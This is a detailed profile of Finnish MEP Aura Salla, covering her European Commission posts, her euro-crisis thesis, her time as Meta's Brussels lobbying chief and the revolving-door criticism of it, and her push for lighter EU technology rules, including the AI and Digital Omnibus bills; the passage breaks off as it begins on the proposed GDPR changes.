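# Aura Salla: career from the European Commission to Meta and the European Parliament

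## Who is Aura Salla, and what did she do before joining Meta?

Aura Salla (born 1984) is a Finnish politician from the National Coalition Party (Kokoomus), Finland's main centre-right party. She has been a Member of the European Parliament (MEP) since July 2024. She worked as an adviser in the European Commission from 2014 to 2020, then ran the Brussels policy office of Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021). In February 2026 she became one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Digital Omnibus, a Commission bill that would change EU data protection law, including the rules on training AI with personal data. Her career has become a matter of public dispute because Meta has to follow those rules.

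Three institutions make EU laws. The Commission, the EU's executive, writes the bill, and in nearly every field only it can do so. It has no vote on the result, but *Irrelevant player?* (2015), an article on the Commission in the euro crisis, argues that its monopoly on proposing laws still gives it considerable influence over the direction of policy. The Parliament and the Council, which is made up of national ministers, then amend the bill, and it becomes law once both approve the same text. Salla is one of the rapporteurs, the MEPs who draft Parliament's position and lead its side of the negotiations, for the Digital Omnibus.

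Two existing EU laws come up throughout her later career. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is the EU's main law on personal data and sets out when organisations may collect and use information about people. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risk, banning a few uses and imposing light duties or none on most.

### Studies and first jobs

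Salla earned a master's degree in political science at the University of Turku in 2011. In her doctoral thesis, *The Euro Crisis 2010–2014*, Salla (2021) mentions studying European integration at the University of Helsinki and at Leipzig University in Germany during her bachelor's and master's years, but leaves out Turku. Both accounts can be true, since Finnish students may count courses taken elsewhere towards their degree. The European Internet Forum, a network that brings MEPs and technology companies together, lists both the Turku degree and the Leipzig courses in its *Speaker profile*.

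The same profile, from her time at Facebook, lists two jobs she held in Finland before she went to Brussels. She was a speechwriter and political adviser in the Finnish Parliament, then a project manager at a consultancy called Recommended Finland, where she specialised in public affairs (managing an organisation's dealings with government, often including lobbying) and EU communications. The profile doesn't date either job, but both came before the summer of 2014.

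Salla's biographies show that she worked as a political adviser in parliament and then at a consultancy before joining the European Commission. Some descriptions call this period Finnish civil service, but the biographies do not support that. A civil servant usually works for a ministry or public agency and stays on when the government changes, whereas a parliamentary adviser works for politicians and a consultancy is a private business. Slush's *Aura Salla*, a later profile from the Helsinki start-up conference, lists the same two jobs and no ministry post. Helsingin Kokoomus' *Kansanedustaja, VTT Aura Salla kokoomuksen ehdokkaaksi eurovaaleihin*, which announced her 2024 candidacy, traces her EU career back only to the Commission in 2014, although her party's Helsinki branch had every reason to list public service. Salla had therefore worked in private-sector public affairs before joining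 the Commission, though these biographies do not name the consultancy's clients.

### A lost election and a job in Brussels

Salla first stood for the European Parliament in May 2014 but did not win a seat. Finland votes as a single constituency in these elections, each voter picks one candidate, and a party's seats go to the people on its list with the most personal votes. On the National Coalition Party's list, which included Salla, Alexander Stubb came first with 148,190 votes and Sirpa Pietikäinen won a seat with 49,842, according to Statistics Finland's *Finnish members of the European Parliament elected in the European Parliament elections* (2014). Salla's total must therefore have been below Pietikäinen's.

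The election still led indirectly to a job for her. Olli Rehn, the Finnish commissioner for economic and monetary affairs, won a seat for the rival Centre Party and left the Commission to take it. Jyrki Katainen, who had led the National Coalition Party since 2004 and the Finnish government since 2011, replaced him. Salla joined Katainen's cabinet at the Commission in August 2014.

A commissioner's cabinet is a small team of personal political advisers. Permanent officials in the Commission's departments draft the bills, and the cabinet acts as the link between them and the commissioner. Each member follows a set of files, briefs the commissioner on them, and tells the department what the commissioner will and won't accept. Members also bargain with other commissioners' cabinets, because the commissioners adopt every major proposal as a group. The heads of cabinet go through the agenda and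 settle most disputes before the commissioners meet, leaving them only the hardest ones. Someone who has worked in a cabinet knows how a bill takes shape at a stage when outsiders see very little of it, and knows whom to contact.

Salla's first three months came at the end of José Manuel Barroso's second Commission. When Jean-Claude Juncker's Commission took office in November 2014, Katainen became its vice-president for jobs, growth, investment and competitiveness, and she stayed with him until 2016. Accounts of her rank differ slightly. The Parliament Magazine's *Movers and Shakers* (2020), a column of Brussels appointments, calls her Katainen's assistant, which would be a more junior post in a cabinet. Salla and the speaker profiles describe her as a political adviser and member of the cabinet. Her own description is more reliable, because the column's notice is only two lines long and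 is also imprecise about her next job.

Salla then worked from 2016 to March 2020 as a foreign policy and communications adviser at the European Political Strategy Centre (EPSC), the Commission's in-house think tank under Juncker. EPSC advisers wrote analysis and strategy for the president and his staff, often on questions several years ahead. Unlike cabinet staff, they had no bills to steer. Salla names the Commission's white paper on the future of Europe as one of her priorities there. Juncker presented it in March 2017, after the British vote to leave the EU. It set out five scenarios for the remaining 27 countries, ranging from cutting the EU back to little more than its single market to sharing far more power in all policy areas.

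In both posts she was a temporary agent, meaning that she worked on a limited contract and had not come in through the competitions that select permanent EU officials. This part of her career before Meta comes closest to civil service, but it was European and fairly political. *The new EU leadership*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), recounts that Juncker dropped the purely technocratic approach and encouraged his team to behave more like politicians.

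Salla's biographies record work on the economy, foreign policy and communications during these years, with no sign that she worked on technology law, her later specialism. The GDPR became law in 2016, while she was in the Commission, but the justice commissioner, Věra Jourová, was responsible for data protection, and another vice-president, Andrus Ansip, for the digital single market. Salla left with a close knowledge of how the Commission operates.

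### Party office and a second candidacy

While at the EPSC, Salla also rose in the National Coalition Party. In her thesis she says only that she belonged to the party's leadership, but according to the speaker profiles, she chaired its Party Council from 2018 to 2020. Salla or her staff probably supplied those profiles, although her thesis is consistent with the title. "Party Council" is most likely a translation of *puoluevaltuusto*, and if so the post carried some weight. Under the rules of the National Coalition Party (2014), the party congress has the highest authority. The *puoluevaltuusto* decides almost everything else between congresses, but it may not change the party's rules, dissolve the party or choose its own members. The post was separate from that of party leader, which Petteri Orpo held in those years.

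For about two years, Salla advised the Commission's leadership while holding a senior office in a national party that belongs to the European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right political family from which Juncker also came. This was not unusual in a Commission that recruited political advisers from parties, but it shows that she had never given up on elected politics.

In 2019 she stood for the European Parliament again and lost again. The National Coalition Party won three seats, all taken by sitting MEPs. Statistics Finland's *European Parliament elections* (2019) lists 77,588 votes for Pietikäinen, 70,687 for Henna Virkkunen and 64,560 for Petri Sarvamaa, so Salla must have received fewer than Sarvamaa. Virkkunen later became the Commission's vice-president for technology, and the Digital Omnibus came from her part of the Commission.

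Salla stayed at the Commission after Juncker's term ended in late 2019. She left in March 2020 and started at Facebook on 18 May.

### The doctoral thesis

Salla had not finished her doctorate when she joined Facebook. She had begun her research at Turku in 2017, and during those years she also lectured on the European economy at universities including Harvard and held a fellowship at the École des Ponts Business School in Paris. She completed the thesis at weekends and on holidays while working for Facebook. The university dates it 12 November 2021, two weeks after the company renamed itself Meta.

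Salla asks how, when and why the Commission's role changed during the euro crisis, between 2010 and 2014, and what the change meant for the debate over the EU's future. Countries that adopted the euro had promised to keep their yearly budget deficits under 3 per cent of GDP and their public debt under 60 per cent, but governments that broke the promise faced few consequences. When the financial crisis reached Europe, Greece came close to defaulting on its debt. Ireland, Portugal, Spain, Italy and Cyprus also got into serious trouble, for reasons that differed by country, such as a collapsed banking sector in Ireland and a burst housing bubble in Spain. The Commission, the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund, together known as the Troika, set the conditions for rescue loans and monitored whether governments met them.

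Her method is argumentative discourse analysis, which looks for the recurring storylines that speakers use to justify what they do. She collected the Commission's agendas, press releases, speeches and statements from those five years and grouped the arguments in them under common themes. Three discourses came out of this:

- The distrust discourse takes in the split between northern and southern countries, the talk of Greece leaving the euro, and the fear of losing national sovereignty.
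- Under power she puts the question of who was in charge, and by what democratic right.
- Solidarity covers austerity and its social costs.

She then compared these with elections, opinion polls and press coverage, mainly from the six crisis countries but also from Germany and international newspapers.

Salla concludes that the Commission became more political in how it acted and talked. It designed and then ran the euro area's new economic procedures, supervised and coordinated national policies, and most decisions about the euro area's economic governance came to depend on it. She adds that the EU reforms itself through crises. In her view, the reforms go through most efficiently when they happen quietly, but "trust perishes in silence". As a remedy, she proposes a European public sphere, meaning news and debate shared by people across member states.

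Other scholars disagree about whether the Commission gained or lost from the crisis. Bauer and Becker (2014), in *The European Commission's stronger role in economic governance*, call it an unexpected winner that lost some of its power to set the agenda but gained a great deal as a manager. For example, since 2011, when the Commission recommends a fine against a euro country for breaking the deficit rules, the fine goes ahead unless a qualified majority in the Council votes to stop it. Da Conceição-Heldt (2016), in *The European Commission experienced a 'subtle disempowerment' during the Eurozone crisis*, argues that the Commission's new tasks hid a loss of standing relative to other institutions, especially the European Central Bank.

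Salla is much closer to Bauer and Becker, whose work she cites, but goes further by counting agenda-setting among the sources of the Commission's new strength. The speeches and press releases she uses are very good evidence that the Commission had begun to talk more politically, but weaker evidence for the other half of her conclusion, that it had gained power. Testing that would require knowing who got their way when the Commission, the central bank and the national governments disagreed, and the Commission's own statements are a poor source for this.

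Salla is open about having worked in the Commission, the institution she was studying. She argues that the experience helped her catch nuances in its language, and says that her research covers the years before she arrived. There was in fact a small overlap, because she joined in August 2014, within the last year of the five-year period, and went straight to the commissioner responsible for the euro. Those few months are unlikely to have biased the result, and two outside academics, Stefan Gänzle of the University of Agder and Hanna Tuominen of the University of Helsinki, reviewed the work. She is vaguer about her employer at the time of writing, Facebook. In the acknowledgements she says only that she was looking at the EU as an outsider in the private sector. The omission matters less than it would have in a thesis on data protection, because Facebook had no obvious stake in how historians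 judge the Commission's handling of Greek debt.

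## What did she do as Meta's head of EU affairs?

Salla was Meta's chief lobbyist in Brussels. She ran its policy office there from 18 May 2020 until April 2023, when she won a seat in the Finnish Parliament. Her title was Public Policy Director, Head of EU Affairs, though Slush lists her as "Managing Public Policy Director", which may reflect a promotion. Bruegel, a Brussels economics think tank where she spoke in September 2021, describes the job as overseeing Facebook's dealings on EU policy with the EU institutions and the member states. According to Digital Watch's *Facebook’s new head of EU Affairs comes from the EPSC*, the job also covered WhatsApp, Instagram and the virtual-reality brand Oculus. In March 2021 she told the Finnish newspaper Maaseudun Tulevaisuus that she was in her dream job.

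In Brussels, Salla was responsible for Meta's whole lobbying team, according to *Call to withdraw European Parliament's Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment*, a letter by several watchdog groups published for Transparency International EU (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026). Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, was more senior. He led the company's policy work worldwide and handled some of the most prominent European contacts himself.

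The size of that team depends on who counts as a lobbyist. LobbyFacts' *Meta Platforms Ireland Limited and its various subsidiaries*, a database entry based on the EU's lobbying register, lists 41 people for 2022, but together they did the work of about 18 full-time staff. Ten worked on EU lobbying full time, and 24 spent a quarter of their time on it or less. Some of the 41 probably reported to other managers. Meta put its EU lobbying costs for 2023, the year she left, at between €9 million and €10 million.

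### How the Commission cleared the move

Under Article 16 of the EU Staff Regulations, people who leave the Commission need its permission for any new job they take within two years. If the job relates to their work of the previous three years and could conflict with the Commission's legitimate interests, it may forbid the job or attach conditions.

Salla's case called for a check because some of her subjects at the Commission also concerned Facebook. She had spent her last months there in IDEA, the advisory service that replaced the EPSC. The biographies mention only foreign policy and communications, but Corporate Europe Observatory's *From Facebook friends to lobby consultants* (2020), a report by a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence, gives a fuller list: cybersecurity, hybrid threats (hostile acts that mix methods such as hacking and propaganda), disinformation,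 election interference, defence and Russia. European politicians had been questioning Facebook about disinformation and elections since 2018, when it emerged that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained millions of users' data for political campaigns.

She told the Commission about the Facebook job on 31 March 2020 and announced it on Twitter on 6 May. Senior Commission officials congratulated her, including some from the department that regulates online platforms, although the Commission did not approve the move until 13 May. In *The revolving door* (2022), Corporate Europe Observatory and its German counterpart LobbyControl write that she started work a month before the approval. Corporate Europe Observatory's own 2020 report, which dates each step and quotes the decision, contradicts this and puts the approval five days before her first day.

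The approval came with three conditions. For six months, Salla could have no professional contact with IDEA on Facebook's behalf, even at its events. For a year, she could not lobby the Commission on matters related to her last three years of work there. She also could not exploit confidential knowledge of its policies, strategy or internal processes.

These conditions left her free to lobby the Parliament and national governments, and to lobby the Commission itself on subjects she had not handled there, which arguably included competition between platforms. She could also advise colleagues on whom to approach, how and when, as Corporate Europe Observatory points out. The Commission did not set up any way of checking that she complied. Between July and November 2020, for instance, LobbyFacts lists three meetings between Facebook and commissioners at which disinformation was on the agenda.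 Salla would have breached the conditions by lobbying at any of them, but the entries name only the Commission's participants. Neither Corporate Europe Observatory nor the MEPs who criticised the move alleged that she had broken the conditions. Facebook told the group that she was working "in strict compliance" with the decision, but did not comment on the concerns about a conflict of interest.

The Commission took most of the criticism. In *That's why an EU ethics body* (2020), Daniel Freund, a German Green MEP, faults it for not using its power to ban the move. Freund, who was drafting Parliament's plan for an independent ethics body, added that the officials who judge these cases may soon be asking for permission themselves. In 2019 the Commission approved 957 requests from staff who had left or were on unpaid leave, and refused six. This very low refusal rate doesn't prove that the Commission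 approved moves it should have blocked. Corporate Europe Observatory accepts that many of the moves were probably harmless and says it had no access to the reasons for each decision. The lack of monitoring is the more serious weakness, because it leaves compliance with a lobbying ban to the good faith of the person and the new employer.

### What Meta wanted from EU law

LobbyFacts lists about 60 meetings between the company and commissioners, their cabinets or the heads of Commission departments during Salla's three years. It leaves out meetings with lower-ranking officials, MEPs and national governments, so the real number of contacts was much higher. Neither these entries nor the watchdogs' reports quote Salla on any of the four main laws then under discussion. The positions known from this period are therefore Meta's, and her job was to promote them whether or not she agreed with all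 of them.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which the Commission proposed in December 2020, governs how online services deal with illegal content and run their platforms. In CSIS's *EU's Perspective on Digital Regulations with the Lead Negotiator*, Christel Schaldemose, the Danish MEP who led Parliament's negotiations on the act, explains that larger platforms have heavier obligations. The largest must assess the risks their services create, for example to elections, and explain how their recommendation systems choose what people see. Facebook had publicly called for roughly this type of regulation in a February 2020 policy paper, which asked governments to judge platforms by their systems for handling harmful content rather than penalise them for each harmful post they missed.

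Advertising was a harder subject, because it brought in nearly all of Facebook's revenue. Some MEPs wanted the DSA to ban adverts that rely on tracking people's behaviour, while the company argued that small businesses needed personalised advertising. One of those MEPs was Alexandra Geese, a German Green and a leading negotiator. *Big Tech tries to soften the blow of Europe's looming crackdown* (Carpenter, 2021) reported that Clegg asked her to dinner and that Google's head of government affairs approached her at her Brussels office. Instead of a general ban, the final law forbids platforms to target adverts at children by profiling them, or at anyone by using sensitive data such as religion or sexual orientation. Many other companies also opposed the wider ban, so Meta's influence on the result is impossible to measure.

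The Digital Markets Act (DMA), which the Commission proposed on the same day, limits what the most powerful platforms, known as gatekeepers, may do to competitors and users. It required Meta to ask users' consent before combining their data across Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and to open its messaging apps to messages from rival services. In public the company said both proposals were on the right track, and it hoped the DMA would rein in Apple, which was about to make apps ask iPhone users for permission to track them. But Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, warned in 2022 that the messaging rule could weaken encryption and the app's defences against spam.

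In November 2020, a month before the Commission published the texts, Meta also discussed the DMA with the cabinet of Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner for competition and digital policy, and the DSA with the cabinet of Thierry Breton, the internal market commissioner. Such early lobbying is allowed and common, since a draft is easier to change than a published bill. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of large technology companies, argues that the industry went well beyond standard engagement with policymakers to derail or weaken the two acts. Both became law in 2022.

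The company's most urgent problem came from the GDPR, which allows personal data to leave the EU only if it remains adequately protected. In July 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield, the arrangement under which thousands of companies sent data to the United States, because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. Facebook fell back on standard contractual clauses, model terms in which the recipient promises to protect the data. Within weeks the Irish data protection authority, its main regulator in the EU, had taken the preliminary view that these were also inadequate. The company wanted to keep using the clauses until the EU and the United States agreed on a replacement for Privacy Shield. In September 2020 it discussed the clauses with Anthony Whelan, the digital adviser to Commission president Ursula von der Leyen.

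In February 2022, Meta told investors in its annual report that without a new arrangement it would probably be unable to offer Facebook and Instagram in Europe. It then denied that it was threatening to leave. On 10 March it discussed the data agreement with Vestager's cabinet, and two weeks later the EU and the United States announced a deal in principle. Many other companies had also wanted a deal, and the two sides had been negotiating for over a year. The letter that Engelbrecht-Bogdanov published claims that Salla lobbied extensively on EU privacy rules, including in the Parliament. That is very likely true of anyone in her post, but the letter gives no example from those years of a meeting she attended or a change she asked for.

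The AI Act was a smaller matter for Meta while Salla was there, so her work involved platforms and data much more than AI. The Commission proposed the act in April 2021, with the strictest duties for "high-risk" systems such as software that sorts job applicants. Meta's main uses of AI, ranking posts and choosing adverts, mostly fell outside that group. The company funded a programme called Open Loop, in which European AI firms tried out parts of the draft and reported where they found it unclear. Only two of the meetings LobbyFacts lists for Salla's time at Meta mention AI, one of them a discussion with Facebook France about AI research in Europe. Six more followed between June and December 2023, after she had left, when negotiators were deciding how to regulate the large models behind chatbots.

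### A lobbyist among the rulemakers

In 2021 Politico put Salla on its Tech 28, a yearly ranking of the people with the most power over European technology, and called her "Zuckerberg's woman in Brussels". According to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Marietje Schaake Included in POLITICO’s Tech 28*, the list had an overall winner and three categories: rulemakers, rulebreakers and visionaries. Salla came eighth among the rulemakers, probably out of nine if the categories were of equal size. She had no vote on any law, so the "rulemaker" label was Politico's judgement of her influence. The journalists' ranking measures reputation more than results, but it shows that she had become prominent in Brussels within about a year and a half.

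Her route into the job was common at the company. One of her predecessors as head of the Brussels office had been an MEP and another a Danish official. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, seven Facebook lobbyists held passes to enter the Parliament in October 2020, and four of them had worked for the EU institutions or for member states' missions to the EU. Two had come straight from the Parliament.

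In a broader count published in September 2022, LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory found that 79 per cent of Google's lobbyists and 71 per cent of Meta's had previously worked for a governmental body, either at EU level or in a member state. The two groups counted only people who held, or had once held, a Parliament pass, and two months in a public post, even as an intern, was enough to qualify. By that date LobbyFacts listed 21 people who had ever held a pass for Meta, so 71 per cent would be about 15 of them. The percentages show that the practice was widespread, but they are a poor measure of how much inside knowledge the companies gained, because the numbers are small and interns are counted alongside senior officials. The speed of the moves is more telling. In 13 cases across the two companies, the person had moved within two years of leaving public office. Salla was one of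 the quickest, at about three months.

There is a reasonable case for hiring former officials. Officials and MEPs write rules for products they have never built, so they need companies to tell them what a clause would do in practice, such as whether an encrypted app can exchange messages with a rival's and stay secure. A former official knows when in the process that information is useful and how to explain it to people who are not engineers. Salla knew the process very well and had worked on disinformation and cybersecurity policy, though she had no background in engineering or data protection law.

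Employers, however, tend to emphasise experience in or with government rather than technical explanation. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook's job adverts for Brussels asked for "solid experience with working with politicians and government officials", including the most senior. When the American law firm Paul, Weiss hired a director from the Commission's competition department in 2024, it cited his long experience of merger cases as a benefit to clients. Emily O'Reilly, who was then the European Ombudsman and investigated complaints about the EU institutions, wrote that the firm evidently expected major benefits from his inside knowledge and that such moves can have a "corrosive effect" on public trust (Euronews, 2024).

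## How did she reach the European Parliament, and what does she argue there?

Salla left Meta when Helsinki voters elected her to the Finnish Parliament in April 2023. Fourteen months later she won a seat in the European Parliament on her third attempt. There she argues for fewer and simpler EU technology rules, mainly because she thinks paperwork holds European companies back. She has said very little about severe risks from AI.

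### Fifteen months in the Finnish Parliament

Her term in the Finnish parliament began on 5 April 2023. Her party, the National Coalition Party, had come first in the election, and its leader, Petteri Orpo, became prime minister in June. A 2026 speaker biography from the European Innovation Council, an EU fund for start-ups, describes her as active in international and EU affairs in parliament. She was a member of the Grand Committee, which handles EU matters. Finnish ministers have to explain to this committee what they plan to support in the Council of the EU, and it can press them to take a different line.

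She also joined Finland's delegations to the Nordic Council, where parliamentarians from the Nordic countries make recommendations to their governments, and to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE). The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. According to PACE's *Ms Aura SALLA*, she represented Finland there from 9 October 2023 to 14 April 2024. She was a full member of the committee on legal affairs and human rights, and stood in for another Finn, Kimmo Kiljunen, on the political affairs committee. PACE elects the judges of the European Court of Human Rights but can't pass binding laws, and she had little time to influence its work in six months.

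### The 2024 European election

When Helsingin Kokoomus announced Salla's candidacy, it presented her as a specialist in EU policy. It quoted her as wanting a self-sufficient EU that keeps to its core tasks, including the economy, the environment and climate, security and democracy. She also wanted a debate about EU rules that affect daily life, on subjects from smartphones and banks to food and Finnish nature, and called for the EU to reopen trade talks with the United States as soon as possible. Technology was one of several themes in the announcement.

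Salla received 39,708 personal votes in June 2024. Finland had 15 seats to fill, and under its open-list system a vote for a candidate is also a vote for the candidate's party. Officials add up the votes for each party's list, then credit the whole total to the party's most popular candidate, half to the second, a third to the third, and so on. The 15 candidates with the highest resulting figures nationwide win seats. A candidate therefore needs a strong party as well as a good personal result. The Left Alliance's Li Andersson drew 247,723 votes, which raised her party's total enough for Jussi Saramo to win a seat with 4,918 votes of his own.

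Four National Coalition Party candidates, including Salla, won seats. Mika Aaltola (95,757 votes) and Pekka Toveri (88,712) finished well ahead of her. Henna Virkkunen also won but gave up her seat to join the Commission, and Sirpa Pietikäinen, who had finished behind Salla with 34,987 votes, replaced her. Salla's total was lower than that of any of the party's three winners in 2019, so she probably would not have been elected without the party's fourth seat.

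Her term as an MEP began on 16 July 2024, and Maaret Castrén replaced her in the Finnish Parliament.

### Committees and other posts

MEPs do most of their detailed work on bills in committees. A full member votes there, while a substitute may attend, speak and vote in place of an absent full member. Salla's first committee posts date from 19 July 2024, according to Parltrack, a website that republishes Parliament's records. She was a full member of the Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs, which deals with banking and the euro, subjects close to that of her thesis. She was also a substitute in the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO), one of the two committees that had negotiated the AI Act.

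She soon moved from the economic committee to the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE), which also covers telecoms, cybersecurity and much of digital policy. Her Parltrack record, which includes a declaration of interests she revised on 25 September 2024, still lists her in the economic committee. The EPP group's website listed her under ITRE by 22 November, so she most likely switched between those dates. Neither record includes a reason, though ITRE better suited an MEP who wanted to specialise in technology.

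She later also became a substitute on the Committee on Budgets. The European Parliament's *Parlamentin syksy 2026* (2026), a booklet in which Finland's MEPs set out their plans for the autumn, confirms that she is currently a full member of ITRE and a substitute on IMCO and Budgets.

Since 19 September 2024 she has also been a member of Parliament's delegation for relations with India and a substitute on the delegations for Canada and for Southeast Asia. Delegations maintain contact with other countries' parliaments and do not amend bills.

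Her work with small businesses fits her political argument more closely. She belongs to the intergroup on small and medium-sized enterprises, an informal group of MEPs from different parties with no legislative power. The EPP group's website described her as a member in May 2026 and as co-chair in June, so she may have become co-chair that spring. She is also a member of the intergroup on attracting investment and a vice-president of SME Europe, a small-business organisation linked to the EPP.

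### The case for lighter technology rules

In SME Europe's *A strong voice*, a page of statements by its leading members, Salla gives four reasons why companies leave Europe: regulatory burden, a fragmented market, uncertainty, and a lack of risk capital (money from investors willing to back young firms that may fail). She wants the EU to be a place where innovation "thrives, not dies under the paperwork".

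Her plans for autumn 2026 apply this to digital law. She wants to cut reporting and administrative duties, remove overlapping rules, and make it easier for companies to adopt AI and cloud services. She says the rules should be clear and predictable, and that Europeans should keep strong data protection. In these plans she doesn't name any article of the AI Act that she would repeal or rewrite, so her position on that law is a general preference for fewer duties and less duplication.

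Besides deregulation, Salla calls for "technological sovereignty", meaning that Europe should depend less on technology from elsewhere, and for more investment in semiconductors, cloud computing, AI and quantum technology. She believes these industries need affordable clean energy and strong electricity grids as well as better regulation. At the European Innovation Council's 2026 summit, she spoke in a session on "EU Inc", a plan for a single type of company that a start-up could use throughout the EU. The plan addresses fragmentation and has little to do with the rules that Meta lobbied on.

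Two of her early interviews as an MEP dealt more directly with large technology companies. In Bruegel's January podcast *The EU vs. Big Tech* (2025), she discussed the Digital Markets Act, GDPR enforcement and control over data with the competition economist Fiona Scott Morton. A few weeks later she spoke to Murad Ahmed for the Financial Times' *Tech in 2025* (2025). The episode's description presents her as a critic of the EU's approach who thinks its rules may harm Europe's own technology industry. According to the description, she says the rules "will work to rein in Big Tech", but "will" is almost certainly a slip for "won't", since the sentence continues "and may even harm".

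The argument about paperwork is much stronger for the GDPR than for the Digital Markets Act. The GDPR applies to almost any company that handles personal data, including small ones with no legal department. The Digital Markets Act applies only to a handful of gatekeepers, so it creates no paperwork for Finnish start-ups. It could still hurt them indirectly, for example if a platform they advertise on releases new features late in Europe. But they could also benefit, because the act is meant to stop gatekeepers from shutting out smaller rivals.

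Fragmentation also complicates her case, because common EU rules are one of the main ways to reduce it. The GDPR replaced a patchwork of national data protection laws, and the AI Act was partly meant to prevent a new patchwork for AI. Overlap between EU laws is a burden that can be removed without weakening anyone's protection. Cutting the duties themselves could weaken it, because regulators rely on some of that paperwork to find out what a company has done.

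LobbyControl, the German group that helped count former officials among Meta's lobbyists, has said that her positions are close to the industry's. This is fair on reporting duties, and Meta also appealed to the interests of small firms when it defended personalised advertising. But her views are equally close to those of her party and of the present Commission, which has made simplification one of its main aims. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, also criticised the burden of EU technology rules in his 2024 report on competitiveness. Her agreement with the industry therefore doesn't show where she got her opinions. She was due to appear at the Brussels Tech and Society Summit, an event for policymakers and digital-rights groups where she might have debated such critics, but her appearance was cancelled.

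Other Finnish MEPs have similar concerns but propose different solutions. Saramo, who sits with Salla in ITRE, also wants Europe to depend less on American technology and finance. In the autumn booklet, he proposes taxing the profits of American digital giants and introducing a digital euro as an alternative to Visa and Mastercard. Maria Guzenina, a Social Democrat in IMCO, wants clear laws to make online platforms safer, especially for vulnerable users, and more effort to enforce the Digital Services Act. In her entry, Salla mentions neither taxing platforms nor enforcing the existing rules against them.

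### The AI Omnibus and the risks of AI

The clearest test of these ideas so far has been the AI Omnibus, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 to simplify the AI Act. Salla did not lead the work on it. Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026) names the two rapporteurs as Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the EPP, and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal. Kokalari acted for the IMCO committee, where Salla is only a substitute. Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 26 March 2026 and reached a deal with the Council on 7 May (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

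The law mainly delays parts of the AI Act. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026 but will now start on 2 December 2027, according to the European Outdoor Group's *European Parliament adopts Provisional agreement on AI Omnibus* (2026), a notice to businesses. For AI built into other products as a safety component, the date is 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The stated reason is that companies need technical standards and guidance before they can comply. People who apply for jobs through AI screening software will therefore wait 16 months longer for the act's protections.

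*AI Act* (2026), the European Parliament's press release on the final vote, lists two further changes. One prevents the AI Act and the EU's machinery law from imposing overlapping safety rules on the same product, the kind of duplication Salla complains about. The other bans "nudifier" tools, which make fake naked images of real people, and the use of AI to create child sexual abuse material.

Parliament approved the law on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council voted on adoption on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that 167 EPP members voted in favour, none voted against, one abstained and 16 did not vote. Salla therefore did not vote against the law and very probably voted for it. Even a vote in favour would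 reveal little about her, because 114 Social Democrats and 35 Greens also supported it. Most votes against came from the Left group and non-attached members, and most members of the groups to the right of the EPP abstained.

The delay is also relevant to her claim about competitiveness. Most of the high-risk rules still do not apply, and none did when Salla entered Parliament, so they can't have directly caused companies to leave Europe before then. They may have added to the uncertainty she describes, since a firm that builds recruitment software has to plan for duties several years ahead. But postponing the rules prolongs that uncertainty unless the standards are ready by the new dates.

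Salla has said little publicly about AI risk. Her plans for autumn 2026 mention AI only as a technology that Europe should develop and adopt. They don't discuss misuse, accidents or the possibility of people losing control of very capable systems. Two other Finnish MEPs discussed AI risks in the same booklet, so lack of space doesn't fully explain the omission. Guzenina warns that AI makes cyberattacks cheaper, more advanced and larger in scale. Anna-Maja Henriksson, a liberal, wants to promote responsible use of AI but says the EU must also be able to counter its dangers.

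Salla's silence does not mean she thinks the risks are small. She worked on cybersecurity and hybrid threats at the Commission, and lists Europe's security among her aims. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including the risk of losing control of a model. These duties are the most important part of the law for severe AI risk, and it is unclear from her general calls for lighter rules whether she would keep them as they are.

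### The remark about abolishing Parliament

In November 2025, six days before the Commission published its omnibus bills, a Finnish online programme released an interview in which Salla went much further than simplifying digital law. She said the European Parliament could be abolished and its legislative powers passed to the Council to cut EU bureaucracy. National ministers would then decide on EU laws without a directly elected chamber.

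Abolishing the Parliament has a serious argument behind it, but it would be a poor way to reduce bureaucracy. The argument is that ministers answer to national parliaments, which voters know better and care about more. Only about four in ten Finns voted in the 2024 European election, far fewer than in the national one a year earlier. But without the European Parliament, the Commission would still write the bills, and governments would still add their own demands to them. Citizens would also lose the EU institution whose members they elect directly, and more of the bargaining would take place in Council meetings that are closed to the public. This is hard to reconcile with Salla's own thesis, in which she warned that quiet reforms make citizens lose trust in the EU.

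The change would require every member state to ratify a new treaty, so it has almost no chance of happening soon. The remark is better evidence of how strongly she feels about EU bureaucracy than of what she is trying to pass.

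## Is her Meta past a conflict of interest in her work on the Digital Omnibus?

Salla's past at Meta is probably not a conflict of interest under the European Parliament's rules, whose definition covers private interests and does not mention former employers. Her critics still have a fair complaint, because she is leading negotiations on privacy law, a subject Meta paid her to lobby on until 2023, and the rules let her decide for herself whether she had a conflict. There is no evidence so far that she has used the role to help Meta. By one privacy group's count, the amendments in her name loosen privacy protection far more often than they tighten it, but the same is true of her political group as a whole.

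### What the bill would change

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, together with the AI Omnibus. The bill would merge several laws on data sharing into one, create a single place for companies to report cyber incidents, and let people save their cookie choices in their browser. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, a summary of the proposal, puts the possible savings at €5 billion or more by 2029. Most of the controversy is about two changes to the GDPR.

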